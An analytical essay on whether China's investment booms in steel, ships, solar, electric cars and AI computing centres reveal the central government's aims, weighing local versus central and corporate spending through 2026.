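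Hao and Li (2026), in *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China*, collected prices and subsidies for electric models on sale in 79 cities from 2015 to 2024. National cash subsidies averaged about 9,200 yuan a car and local ones about 700, not weighted by sales. An exemption from the national purchase tax was worth another 18,400 yuan. These figures leave out some generous local help. In Shanghai, buyers of electric cars didn't have to take part in the licence plate auction, where a plate for a petrol car sold for roughly 90,000 yuan.

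The scheme also attracted fraud. In 2016 the finance ministry named five manufacturers that had claimed about 1 billion yuan in subsidies for vehicles they had not finished or had never built. An analyst who measured progress by reported production would have counted some cars that didn't exist. The fraud reveals little about Beijing's aims, however, since the ministry exposed it and the government kept subsidising real cars. The government reduced the national cash subsidy in steps and ended it after 2022.

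By 2024 electric cars made up about 45 per cent of sales, up from 1 per cent in 2015. To find out why, Hao and Li used a model of the car market and changed one group of factors at a time from its 2015 level to its 2024 level. The effect of each change depends on which others came first, since cheap batteries matter more once good cars exist, so Hao and Li averaged the effects over every possible order. Better cars accounted for about 45 per cent of the rise, a wider choice of models for 15 per cent and cheaper batteries for 8 per cent.

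The figure for subsidies was minus 14 per cent because they were smaller in 2024 than in 2015. In a separate calculation, removing the remaining support in 2024 reduced the electric share by 23 to 33 per cent. Only the second result measures the effect of having subsidies at all, so a reader who mistook the first for it could wrongly conclude that Beijing had wasted its money.

The wider choice of models came from many companies entering the market. In some cities buyers could choose from more than 200 battery-electric models in a single year. The traditional state-owned carmakers were not the most successful. When the 2024 subsidies are removed in the economic model, they keep only 11 per cent of their electric business, while BYD, Tesla and a group of newer companies keep 16 to 27 per cent. An observer in 2015 who expected central support to produce state-owned champions would have been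 wrong about which companies would benefit.

China became the world's largest car exporter in 2023, although most of the cars it exported that year still ran on petrol. In *China's EV boom enters a phase of overcapacity cleanup*, Yu (2026) describes an industry that no other country has found easy to match but that now has too many factories.

### Made in China 2025

Ships and electric cars appeared in Made in China 2025, the State Council's 2015 plan to upgrade ten groups of manufacturing industries. Observers could see from its list which sectors Beijing favoured, without needing spending data.

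Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li studied the plan's effects on listed companies. They found that companies involved in it received more innovation subsidies, but found little evidence that productivity rose. The result resembles what Branstetter, Li and Ren found for government grants in general. Both findings are equally poor evidence of what Beijing wanted, because leaders who aimed to replace foreign suppliers might accept low productivity for a long time.

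### The answers side by side

| Boom | What the centre said it wanted | Who spent | What an observer would have inferred | What later proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, from 2004 | Less capacity in fewer, larger mills | Mostly regional governments and their companies, with demand from central stimulus | Beijing wants to dominate world steel | Local governments built against central orders |
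| Ships, from 2002 | The largest output in the world by 2015 | Private, state-owned and joint-venture yards, with help from several levels of government | Beijing wants shipbuilding very badly | Right about the sector, probably too high on determination, and the purpose is still uncertain |
| Solar, to 2013 | Little before 2009, then more solar power and fewer weak producers | Private companies and city governments | A central plan to control the industry | The centre adopted an industry that cities had built |
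| Solar, from 2020 | Growth at first, then an end to below-cost sales | Manufacturers, many with heavy debts | Beijing wants as many factories as possible | Beijing is now trying to close the weaker ones |
| Electric cars, from 2014 | A strong car industry | The centre through subsidies and tax relief, with local help and company investment | Beijing is determined to build this industry | Right about the sector and roughly right about determination, but state carmakers lagged |
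| Made in China 2025 | Upgraded manufacturing in ten groups of industries | Governments and companies | Rapid gains in the favoured industries | More subsidies, with little sign of higher productivity |

### Whether the waste is deliberate

So many booms have ended in a glut that some analysts doubt the gluts are accidents. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, calls overcapacity "a feature, not a bug" of economic policy under Xi, who, in its view, puts self-reliance and security ahead of profit.

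One can go further and argue that central leaders knowingly accept waste when they name an industry. Officials in Beijing can't know in advance which companies will succeed, but if they name an industry, cities will support hundreds of candidates, largely with their own money. Competition will then ruin most of these companies and leave a few that can beat foreign rivals. Central leaders have watched this happen several times, so they must expect waste when they name the next industry. Electric cars fit this account well, and the two memory chipmakers that survived the chip rush could be further examples.

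If leaders were using waste to select strong companies, we would expect them to stop each investment rush only after those companies had emerged. The evidence that they did so is mixed.

The government tried to restrain steel in 2004, ten years before capacity reached 1.2 billion tonnes. It tried to restrain polysilicon in 2009, a year after the country produced only about 4,000 tonnes. Both attempts came too early to be the last step of a selection process. The ban on new shipyards fits better, because it came in 2009, the year China took the lead in shipbuilding. But ship prices had just collapsed, so a government that had never wanted the excess capacity would also have acted then. The latest solar measures came long after Chinese companies had won most of the world market, which fits either a plan to wait or a slow reaction.

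Defenders of the argument can reply that the orders were never serious. The European Chamber (2016), which represents European companies in China, found that the central government's efforts to curb overcapacity had been ineffective. The central government gives up almost nothing by issuing an order that nobody enforces, so such an order is weak evidence that leaders mind the waste.

The ban on new shipyards did work, though. More than 30 yards a year had opened during the boom, but the number fell to 15 in 2009 and to very few within a couple of years. The late entrants were projects that already had approval, or existing repair and marine-engineering firms that started building ships. Beijing could stop a rush of new entrants when it controlled the permits. At the same time, it gave existing yards more help to invest, and in 2014 it published a "White List" of 60 firms with priority for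 support. An observer could easily mistake this effort to reduce the number of shipbuilders, but not the number of ships, for a loss of interest in the industry.

Beijing's campaign since 2025 against "involution", its term for competition in which companies keep cutting prices and nobody gains, raises a similar question. Regulators have introduced energy limits for solar factories and common rules for calculating costs to identify companies selling below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). The energy limits become binding in January 2027, and the solar companies that Lu quotes expect them to force out the weakest plants.

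Nothing in these measures suggests that Beijing wants a smaller role in the world solar market. Sorensen argues in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that the campaign manages the problem without fixing it, because Chinese households can't buy everything the factories produce. A serious attempt to raise household spending would be better evidence that central leaders wanted to end the cycle, since it would take money from other things they value.

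Official messages abroad are a poor guide to what China's government thinks. In August 2026, while regulators were fighting the solar glut at home, China Daily's *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge* (2026) dismissed foreign complaints about overcapacity as worry over China's growing strength. An official may think both that China has too many weak producers and that its exports are fair. But a government has an obvious reason to deny a charge that could bring tariffs, even if it believes the charge.

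"Deliberate" is too strong a word for most of this record. Central leaders probably foresee that a signal will cause a rush of investment, and they accept some of the waste, but they have also tried to stop the rush when a patient planner would have waited. Steel is the hardest case for the argument because central leaders had not asked for that rush.

Leaders who keep choosing new industries to promote after several gluts evidently care less about returns on investment than about output, jobs or security, or at least think they can't have both. Their tolerance of waste is weaker evidence of how much they care about those goals, because cities, banks and shareholders bear much of the loss.

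The reasons officials give for finally acting against overcapacity may be more informative. In 2009 the State Council warned that overcapacity in steel and other industries would cause factory closures, unemployment and bad bank loans, and officials singled out polysilicon partly because of its energy use. These problems affect the central government, so they suggest what makes it stop tolerating overcapacity.

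### How often the inference worked

Investment correctly indicated the central government's priorities in two of the four industries, ships and electric cars. These successes are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because central plans and speeches had already named both industries. Investment was misleading in steel. In solar it signalled central support too early, because cities were building the industry before the central government had adopted it.

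An analyst could not identify the purpose from spending alone in any of the four industries. Shipyards could serve trade or the navy, and subsidies for electric cars could serve clean air, lower oil imports or a stronger car industry. An analyst could judge the centre's determination reasonably well only for electric cars, where national subsidies made up a large part of the support and could be counted separately. In the other three, relying on total investment meant overstating the centre's determination or attributing local decisions to it.

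Four industries are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Suppose the method has a fixed chance of identifying the right sector, and an analyst begins with no idea what that chance is. After two successes in four attempts, the analyst could be 95 per cent sure only that it lies between about 15 and 85 per cent. The method identified the right purpose in none of the four cases, but its chance of doing so could still be as high as 45 per cent.

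The real uncertainty is greater, because these cases are not independent. The 2008 crisis and the stimulus that followed affected steel, ships and solar at about the same time. The cases are also well known, partly because they produced enormous gluts or exports, so less prominent industries might give different results.

AI differs from these industries in ways that could affect how well the method works. Steel, ships and the first solar boom mostly belong to the years before 2013, when local officials had more freedom to ignore Beijing. A glut of ships or solar panels shows up quickly in world prices, while a computing centre may stand half empty without outsiders noticing. Shipyards could buy steel from many suppliers, but foreign export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, so AI spending may reflect what is available as much as what anyone wants.

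The lesson from steel probably applies best to other industries, because it depends on how China's governments work and hardly at all on the product. If local officials built so much steel capacity after the central government had told them not to, they could build at least as much in an industry it had praised, for reasons that had just as little to do with its aims.

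## Why local governments built AI computing centres

From 2023, provinces, cities and even counties put public money into AI computing centres. Local officials could justify these more easily than the steel capacity they had kept adding for years despite central orders to cut it, because the central government had named computing power as a priority in 2021 and mostly asked only that places not all rush in at once. By 2026, Chinese economists and a Party newspaper were complaining that many of the machines were underused.

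### How many there are

*地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (2026), by the economist Sheng Songcheng, cites a survey that found nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in November 2024 and nearly 400 under construction or planned. By June 2026 the National Data Administration counted more than 500 in operation and nearly 400 under construction or planned, according to 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Cities may have finished most of the first batch and started another of about the same size, or someone may have copied the older "nearly 400" into the newer count.

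Announcements also overstate what gets built. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents in July 2025 and found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

The projects extend to the lower of China's five tiers of government. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing centre. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai that has the advantage of many customers nearby, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre.

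AI is only one of the industries that cities are pursuing. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that researchers at the business newspaper Yicai read the cities' new five-year plans and found that 119 cities mentioned AI, while 257 mentioned drones and light aircraft. China has 293 prefecture-level cities. A mayor who builds a computing centre may simply be pursuing the same industries as other mayors.

### Who paid

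Sheng says local governments and their financing vehicles make up about 35 per cent of investors, but gives no source and doesn't say whether this is a share of money or of projects.

The local government share of 35 per cent probably describes investment in computing centres built for hire, rather than all investment in AI, and leaves out much of what the big companies build for themselves. Radar Digital expects the 13 companies that Rhodium tracks to invest 932 billion yuan in 2026, a rise of 103 per cent, which implies that they invested about 460 billion in 2025. If those companies had supplied the other 65 per cent, local governments would have put in roughly 250 billion. The procurement documents that Reuters reviewed recorded only 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024 and 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. Some local money never passes through such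 tenders, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, divides the market by operator instead. Telecom companies have 28 per cent, public cloud companies 25 per cent and specialist computing firms 22 per cent. If local state platforms are the only other group, they have about a quarter. By either account, local governments are a large minority.

The money for the centres comes from subsidies, financing vehicles and special-purpose bonds. According to Sheng, the State Council's office made the bonds more useful for this purpose in December 2024. It let local governments use bond money as project capital for computing equipment and raised the ceiling on such use from 25 to 30 per cent. Project capital is the owner's own stake, which lenders expect before they lend the rest.

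Suppose a computing centre costs 100 million yuan and the bank requires the owner to put in 20 million first. The city can now raise the 20 million with a bond and borrow the other 80 million from the bank, funding the whole centre with debt. It gives up part of its bond quota but almost nothing from this year's budget, so the spending is very weak evidence of how much the city valued the centre.

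The rule is better evidence of what Beijing wanted, because Beijing chose to make this kind of investment easier. But the same document loosened the rules for many other kinds of project, so it is about equally consistent with Beijing wanting more investment in general and wanting more computing power in particular.

### What cities hoped to get

Sheng argues that many local governments see AI infrastructure as the successor to real estate, and hope to repeat the old cycle in which investment brought growth and growth brought revenue. Sheng thinks they will be disappointed. A centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen people to run it, it doesn't create demand for furniture and appliances as housing does, and its equipment loses most of its value in three to five years. Caixin's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) made such a similar case in English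 five days later that an analyst should count the two as one opinion.

Guo thinks local governments carried habits from property development into running the centres. Many build the halls and wait for tenants, as a developer would, although customers increasingly want someone to tune the machines and deliver finished work. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from commentators. A proper test would compare how much land income cities lost with how many computing centres they built, and neither Sheng nor Guo reports one.

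**Attracting firms.** Local governments also give companies vouchers that cover part of their bill for computing time. Sheng lists annual budgets of 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million in Shenzhen and 50 million in Hubei. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million a year for computing vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers to use AI models. These sums are small compared with the cost of running the centres. One underused western centre with a thousand chips costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, so Hohhot's computing vouchers would cover the running costs of fewer than two such centres. Even so, vouchers can make a centre look busier than it would be if customers paid full price.

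The national programme "Eastern Data, Western Computing" made eight regions national hubs, and other provinces wanted the same status. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen, built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks in the hope of becoming a hub later. Building on that scale outside the programme suggests a local motive, although Beijing created the status Shaanxi was seeking.

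One reason to build the centres was to use surplus wind and solar power. When the grid can't take all the electricity that turbines and panels could produce, the rest is wasted. Dagong Credit reported that in 2025 the wasted share rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent for wind and from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent for solar. A data centre can use some of this electricity because it runs day and night and can be built close to the turbines.

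In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Damien Ma (2026), director of the research centre Carnegie China, argues that Beijing itself now wants computing for this reason. Ma compares two five-year plans. The 2021–2025 plan repeatedly mentioned building data centres, as a kind of new infrastructure. The energy plan published in June 2026 refers instead to "computing power", and treats it as a source of electricity demand to connect directly to clean energy. Ma also points out that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where the grid wastes a lot of renewable power.

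The wording supports the argument better than the map does. The places with wasted wind power also have cheap electricity, cheap land and, in the north, cold weather, so they would attract data centres even if nobody in Beijing cared about the waste. If Ma is right, central leaders have a reason to favour computing centres that has little to do with AI, and a solar glut could lead to more data centres without any change in China's AI ambitions.

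But surplus power can't be the main reason for the whole boom. According to the industry ministry's figures for June 2026, 55.9 per cent of AI computing capacity is in eastern China and 32.6 per cent is in the west (IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026)).

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab is a city of about two million people in Inner Mongolia, some 240 kilometres from Beijing, and until recently it was best known for potatoes. It now has one of the largest clusters of AI computing in Asia, and all four motives apply there to some degree.

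Ulanqab's government signed an agreement with Huawei in 2013 for a cloud data centre costing 1.6 billion yuan, according to Economic Information Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：向“Token之都”迈进* (2026). The ministries named Inner Mongolia a hub eight years later, so here too the national programme gave a new name and new support to something a city had already begun.

It also offered companies ordinary commercial reasons to come. The average temperature is 4.3°C, so outside air can cool the machines for almost ten months a year. Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026) reported that electricity costs data centres 0.32 to 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour and that signals take about two milliseconds to reach Beijing. Since July 2025, a 16-kilometre private line has carried wind and solar power directly to one of the data centres.

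By mid-October 2026 the city had signed 109 projects with more than 7 million server racks and more than 25 gigawatts of computing load. Inner Mongolia News's *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 5 million racks on 17 October. By Sheng's figures, all of China had 12.5 million racks in use in September 2025, so 7 million would be more than half that number.

Electricity use gives a better idea of how much is running. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 9 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The 2026 figure is an average load of about 1 gigawatt, or 4 per cent of the 25 gigawatts the city has signed. If all 25 gigawatts ran at 90 per cent load, they would use nearly 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year. City officials say the undeveloped wind and solar sites around the computing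 park could supply a little over 30 billion.

Most of the money has also been promised rather than spent. 华商韬略's *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026) put total investment in the projects at more than 500 billion yuan, over four times the city's annual economic output. No local government could pay that much, and the companies named on the projects include Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and China Telecom. The industry's revenue in the first eight months of 2026 was 5.68 billion yuan.

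Demand for the part under construction looks solid, however. 金融界's *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026) summarises the findings of reporters from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, who spent 72 hours in Ulanqab. Nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 projects at once. Customers who used to accept a 12-month construction period now sometimes asked for two or three months, because a late building leaves chips worth billions of yuan unused. One project manager faced a penalty of 500,000 yuan for each day of delay, which indicates that the customer needed the building. Inner Mongolia News adds that Ulanqab already provides Beijing with 75,000 petaflops of computing power, out of the 190,000 it had running in October.

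Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026) quotes the head of Inner Mongolia's government, Bao Gang, who compared selling electricity to selling wheat and computing to milling it into flour. He now wants to sell tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and charge for, which he compared to baking bread. The newspaper also visited a village near the park, where the number of restaurants had risen from 4 to 35. Sheng would point out that the restaurants serve construction workers who will leave, but a mayor who also expects to leave may not mind that the extra business is temporary.

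The computing centres in Ulanqab are strong evidence that companies want cheap computing power near Beijing, and fair evidence that Inner Mongolia wants to earn more from its wind. They reveal little about the central government's purpose, because they would suit almost any use of AI.

### Why the figures for idle capacity disagree

Estimates of how much China's computing centres are used range from under 20 per cent to over 70 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

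| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4 per cent, June 2026 | Racks that hold equipment, in computing facilities of all kinds | Industry ministry, reported by IT之家 |
| About 58 per cent | Racks that hold equipment, in commercial data centres | A consultancy cited by Sheng |
| 36.8 per cent, 2025 | Hours of AI chip time used, out of hours supplied | A state research academy cited by 虎嗅网 |
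| About 30 per cent | Average use of computing power in AI computing centres | The server maker Inspur, cited by Sheng |
| 20 to 30 per cent, 2025 | Use of data centres, as estimated by four people | Reuters |

Rack occupancy can overstate how much of a computing centre is in use, because an occupied rack may hold a server that is switched off or has idle chips. Sheng describes a site in eastern China where less than half the racks held equipment and the servers in them were less than 40 per cent used. An official could truthfully report that site's rack occupancy as nearly 50 per cent, although less than 20 per cent of the capacity it was built for was in use (0.5 × 0.4). At a similar site in the west, where the servers were less than 30 per cent used, less than 15 per cent of capacity was in use.

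心智观察所's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists two further measures. One is how much of a training run the chips spend on useful work, since they also spend time waiting for one another or recovering from faults. The other is how much of the computing customers pay for. A centre could do well on every technical measure and still lose money. The article also traces the popular claim that 80 per cent of China's data centres are idle to a JPMorgan report, which repeated an estimate covering many kinds of data centre, not AI centres in particular.

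The 36.8 per cent figure, which Guo presents as the national rate, seems to leave out a large part of the country's machines. It comes from 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied in 2025. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours is the output of about 434,000 chips. By the official capacity figures, China had roughly 750,000 petaflops of AI computing in March 2025. Even if every chip delivered a full petaflop, about as much as Nvidia's H100, that capacity would require 750,000 chips.

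Guo also contrasts it with a vacancy rate of about 1 per cent in North American data centres. Vacancy measures unused space, so the comparable Chinese figure is the 28.6 per cent of racks that are empty. The gap is still large, but much smaller than Guo's comparison suggests.

Averages hide how much use varies by owner, which is the most useful pattern. Guo reports that the best centres with around a thousand chips are 60 to 85 per cent used, while most of those that are state-owned or in the west are 25 to 45 per cent used. The telecom companies make a profit overall, while losses are concentrated among local state platforms, traditional data-centre firms and small centres. In most of these groups, one would expect to find owners who built first and looked for customers afterwards.

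### Idle chips during a shortage

Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost none of the company's AI chips are idle. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025, and its president told investors this was because the company had for a long time been unable to buy the graphics processors it wanted (China Securities Journal, 2026). Meanwhile, local centres had thousands of idle chips, but the companies could not simply rent them, for several reasons.

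Software is perhaps the biggest reason most centres that bought lesser-known chip brands stand idle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving a model to another maker's chip takes engineers and time, and may fail. Huawei's Ascend chips have enough supporting software to justify the effort, and Guo reports that centres using Nvidia or Ascend are full, with new capacity booked in advance.

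Small centres scattered across counties also can't easily replace one large centre for training large models, which takes thousands of fast chips wired closely together. Many cities planned their centres in 2023 and 2024 for companies that would train their own models. Most companies then found they only needed to use or adjust existing models, which is often better done near the customer. Guo says that the network delay between some places and Shanghai is 100 milliseconds, when the work requires 5.

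A shortage and a glut of computing power can therefore exist together. An analyst who hears only about the idle centres may conclude that China has all the computing power it needs and that export controls on chips don't matter. Relying only on Tencent's account could lead to the assumption that every new computing centre meets a need.

Idle chips are also evidence of why people bought them. A company that needed to run a particular model would have tested the chip first, while officials who wanted a project completed by a certain date had less reason to. So a hall of unsuitable chips makes the local explanation more likely for that hall. Export controls complicate this a little, because some buyers knew the chips were second best but could get nothing better.

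### How Beijing tried to slow the rush

Three months after easing the bond rules, the central government began to tighten other rules. In early 2025 the NDRC, the planning ministry, started a nationwide review of data centres. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the review and a document it had seen, reported closer scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and a ban on local governments taking part in small projects. The NDRC also planned to require a signed purchase agreement and a minimum level of use, according to one person familiar with the matter, who did not specify the thresholds.

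These rules are good at separating motives because they allow projects with a signed customer and usually block those built for a mayor's record. Beijing also gives up at least some short-run growth by imposing them. A government that wanted as much computing power as possible, regardless of location, would have had little reason to introduce them.

Other rules are easier to get round. The Strategist reports that Beijing wants data centres to be at least 60 per cent utilised, and allows no new large ones in cities where existing centres are below 50 per cent, but it doesn't define "utilised". Sheng says data centres that want a green label must meet a similar 60 per cent threshold, measured by rack occupancy. If officials check racks, an owner can comply by filling them with cheap servers that do nothing.

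In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a high-level Party meeting whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He also criticised officials who invest hastily and are gone by the time the debts appear, according to The Strategist. By June 2026 China's AI computing capacity was 177 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026). The boom continued after Xi's question, but this may not show that the provincial leaders he was addressing ignored him, since telecom companies and private firms did much of the building.

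Sheng has proposed a stricter rule under which places that use less than 40 per cent of their computing power would get a yellow warning, and those that use less than 30 per cent would get a red one, with new approvals suspended and next year's bond quota cut. The national average is about 30 per cent, so much of the country would start with a yellow or red warning. Beijing has not adopted the proposal, but doing so would be much stronger evidence than any speech that it cares about the waste.

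### Xi in Ulanqab

On 16 October 2026 Xi visited Ulanqab's computing park. Xinhua's official account, *习近平在内蒙古乌兰察布考察* (2026), is favourable in tone and reports that he called the national computing network an important decision of the Party leadership and said the industry had broad prospects. He asked that finished projects run efficiently and that later ones open on schedule. He also told regions to work from their own conditions and to hold a "correct view of political achievements", a stock phrase aimed at officials who build for show. Neither this account nor the English version, *Xi Focus* (2026), contains a warning about a rush into computing.

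The warning reached foreign readers indirectly. *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, quotes Xi as saying that he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and eventually scatters. He also criticised blind competition by places that ignore their own conditions. Newtalk took this from Taiwan's Central News Agency, which took it from Chinese state media. The most likely original is a long narrative of the visit that Xinhua published on 17 October, *“有高远目标，更有耐心有定力”* (2026), whose title translates roughly as "Have lofty goals, but also patience and composure".

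The difference in placement matters because officials closely study the formal account of a leader's visit, and that account included the endorsement but not the remark about rushing in. Two days later, state television's *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026) explained the deeper meaning of the trip and also left out the remark. Newtalk's headline mentioned only the warning. A reader in Taipei and a county head in Gansu could have come away with nearly opposite ideas of what Xi had said.

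The two messages are consistent, because Xi can want Ulanqab to finish its projects and also want a hot, distant county with no customers to drop its own. But when told to "work from your own conditions", each local government judges those conditions itself, and almost any city can find something in its favour, such as a river, a power station or a university.

An official also has to weigh the consequences of ignoring the advice. Suppose a successful computing centre adds 3 points to a mayor's career prospects, and taking the blame for a failed one subtracts 5. With a 5 per cent chance of blame, building adds 2.6 points on average (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5). If Xi's remark raises the chance of blame to 15 per cent, building still adds 1.8. The mayor would hold back only if the chance rose above 37.5 per cent, or if Beijing refused the permit. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates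 why a general warning from even China's most powerful person may change little by itself, while requiring a signed customer could change a lot.

The warning appeared again on 25 November in Study Times, where local officials were more likely to see it. Study Times is the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains the Party's senior officials. Radar Digital reports that the article, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* ("The supply of computing power must avoid a headlong rush", 2026), repeated Xi's October remark. The article describes an early scramble for an "entry ticket", in which local governments claimed land and resources and bought chips without thinking enough about who would use them. It says that platform companies owned by local governments bought low- and mid-grade chips that can't keep up with large models, and that failed projects could leave those companies with lasting debts.

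The article says that the computing industry will keep growing and that the market should play the decisive role in it, although some coverage presented the article as the Party turning against the boom. It gives no order and has no binding force. Its account of motives is more useful than its advice, because a Party newspaper has little to gain from telling officials that their colleagues bought unsuitable chips for bad reasons. An editorial in Yicai the next day went further and blamed the incentives, saying that local governments value computing centres for the tax revenue and GDP they bring.

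Beijing has an interest in this account too, since it attributes the waste to local officials and omits the December 2024 bond rule. But the account is consistent with Guo's findings on which centres stand idle and with what Reuters found in the tenders. It also implies that central leaders did not want all the centres that local governments built.

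## Weighing China's AI spending by who decided it

Local governments paid for many of China's computing centres, but a few internet companies probably spend more on AI than all the cities combined. Those companies set their own budgets, so an analyst has to break down the national total by who decided the spending before using it to judge the central government's aims.

### Two estimates that nearly match

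The estimate of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for 2026 comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright (September 2026). They expect AI capex to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Moody's estimates about $140 billion for 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different things. Tian and Wright count only AI infrastructure, but for a broad group of companies: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the three state telecom operators, Huawei, two AI labs and four companies that rent out data centres. Moody's counts every kind of capex, but for companies that Caixin Global describes as hyperscale cloud providers. That term refers to the companies with the largest cloud data centres and normally excludes telecom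 operators.

A rough sum supports that reading. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 416 billion yuan ($62 billion) a year at that pace. ByteDance may spend up to $70 billion. That brings the total to as much as $132 billion, close to Moody's figure, without counting any telecom operators.

Adding the two estimates would therefore count the internet companies twice. The estimates' agreement isn't strong confirmation either, since both appear to depend on company guidance and on press reports about ByteDance. Such forecasts can also change quickly. In late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026.

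### What ByteDance plans to spend

Tian and Wright call ByteDance's plan the largest contributor to this year's growth, but ByteDance isn't among the 13 companies they list. Their total apparently covers 14. ByteDance isn't publicly traded, and reports of its 2026 budget range from 160 billion yuan to about 470 billion.

Most of the conflict between the reports disappears when they are read in date order. In December 2025, EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* reported the first plan, for 160 billion yuan, including 85 billion for AI processors. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the plan had passed 200 billion yuan by 9 May. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to a growing commitment to AI and more expensive memory chips. On 27 May, the technology site DoNews reported a plan for up to $70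 billion, or 400 to 500 billion yuan.

The $70 billion is a ceiling. In August Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was still considering that amount, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good. In November 观点网's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) repeated the $70 billion figure without giving a year.

The 160 billion yuan figure is therefore out of date, and 200 billion is a reasonable minimum. Judging by Rhodium's total, ByteDance's spending is probably between 200 and 470 billion, and roughly 300 to 400 billion fits best. If ByteDance spent 470 billion and the other three internet companies 416 billion, only 46 billion would be left for three national telecom operators, Huawei and six smaller companies, which seems too little. If ByteDance spent only 200 billion, it could hardly be the largest source of growth, since Tencent's capex rose by about 34 billion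 yuan in the second quarter alone.

### Dividing the total

| Who decided | AI capex in 2026, billion yuan | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | About 416 | Twice their total capex in the first half |
| ByteDance | 200–470 | The May plan and the reported ceiling |
| State telecom operators, Huawei and six smaller companies | 46–316 | The rest of Rhodium's 932 billion |
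| Local governments | 25–250 | Procurement records and Sheng's 35 per cent share, both from earlier years |
| The centre, directly | About 12 | A 60 billion yuan fund, if spent evenly over five years |

On these figures, the four internet companies decided on between 52 and 91 per cent of the spending. The lower figure combines the smallest ByteDance plan with the largest local estimate, and the higher one does the reverse. Some of the companies' capex goes on ordinary equipment or on data centres abroad, so their share of AI capex within China could be a little lower.

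The central fund in the last row is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, launched in 2025 according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Its total capital equals about 6 per cent of one year's spending by the companies in Rhodium's survey. The central government also spends through research grants and tax breaks, and China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists government budgets among the main sources of AI money. The 12 billion is therefore a minimum for central spending, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to rival the internet companies' spending.

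The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that decided it should be built. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and finds that one large technology company leases about a fifth of the country's capacity. If a telecom operator builds a data centre because that company has agreed to lease it, the operator's capital spending mostly reflects the tenant's plans.

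### Who would bear the loss

| Investor | Who bears a loss | What it would have spent without a policy signal | What the centre could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Shareholders, then lenders | Probably most of it | Chip imports, and large sites that need approval |
| State telecom operators | The state as main owner, and other shareholders | Some, since they rent out halls and sell cloud services | Nearly all of it |
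| Local governments | Cities, their financing vehicles and banks | Much less, or the same money on another industry | Most of it, through permits and bond quotas |
| The centre | The central budget | Nothing | All of it |

AI spending is already straining the internet companies' finances. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that ByteDance's profit fell slightly over the same six months, although its revenue rose by around 30 per cent.

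They have commercial reasons to accept this. According to 金融界, the investment bank Jefferies expects Chinese cloud companies to recover much of the money through better-aimed advertising, better shopping recommendations and cheaper software development. A company that stops buying chips may also lose its users to a rival that keeps buying them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), compares the companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

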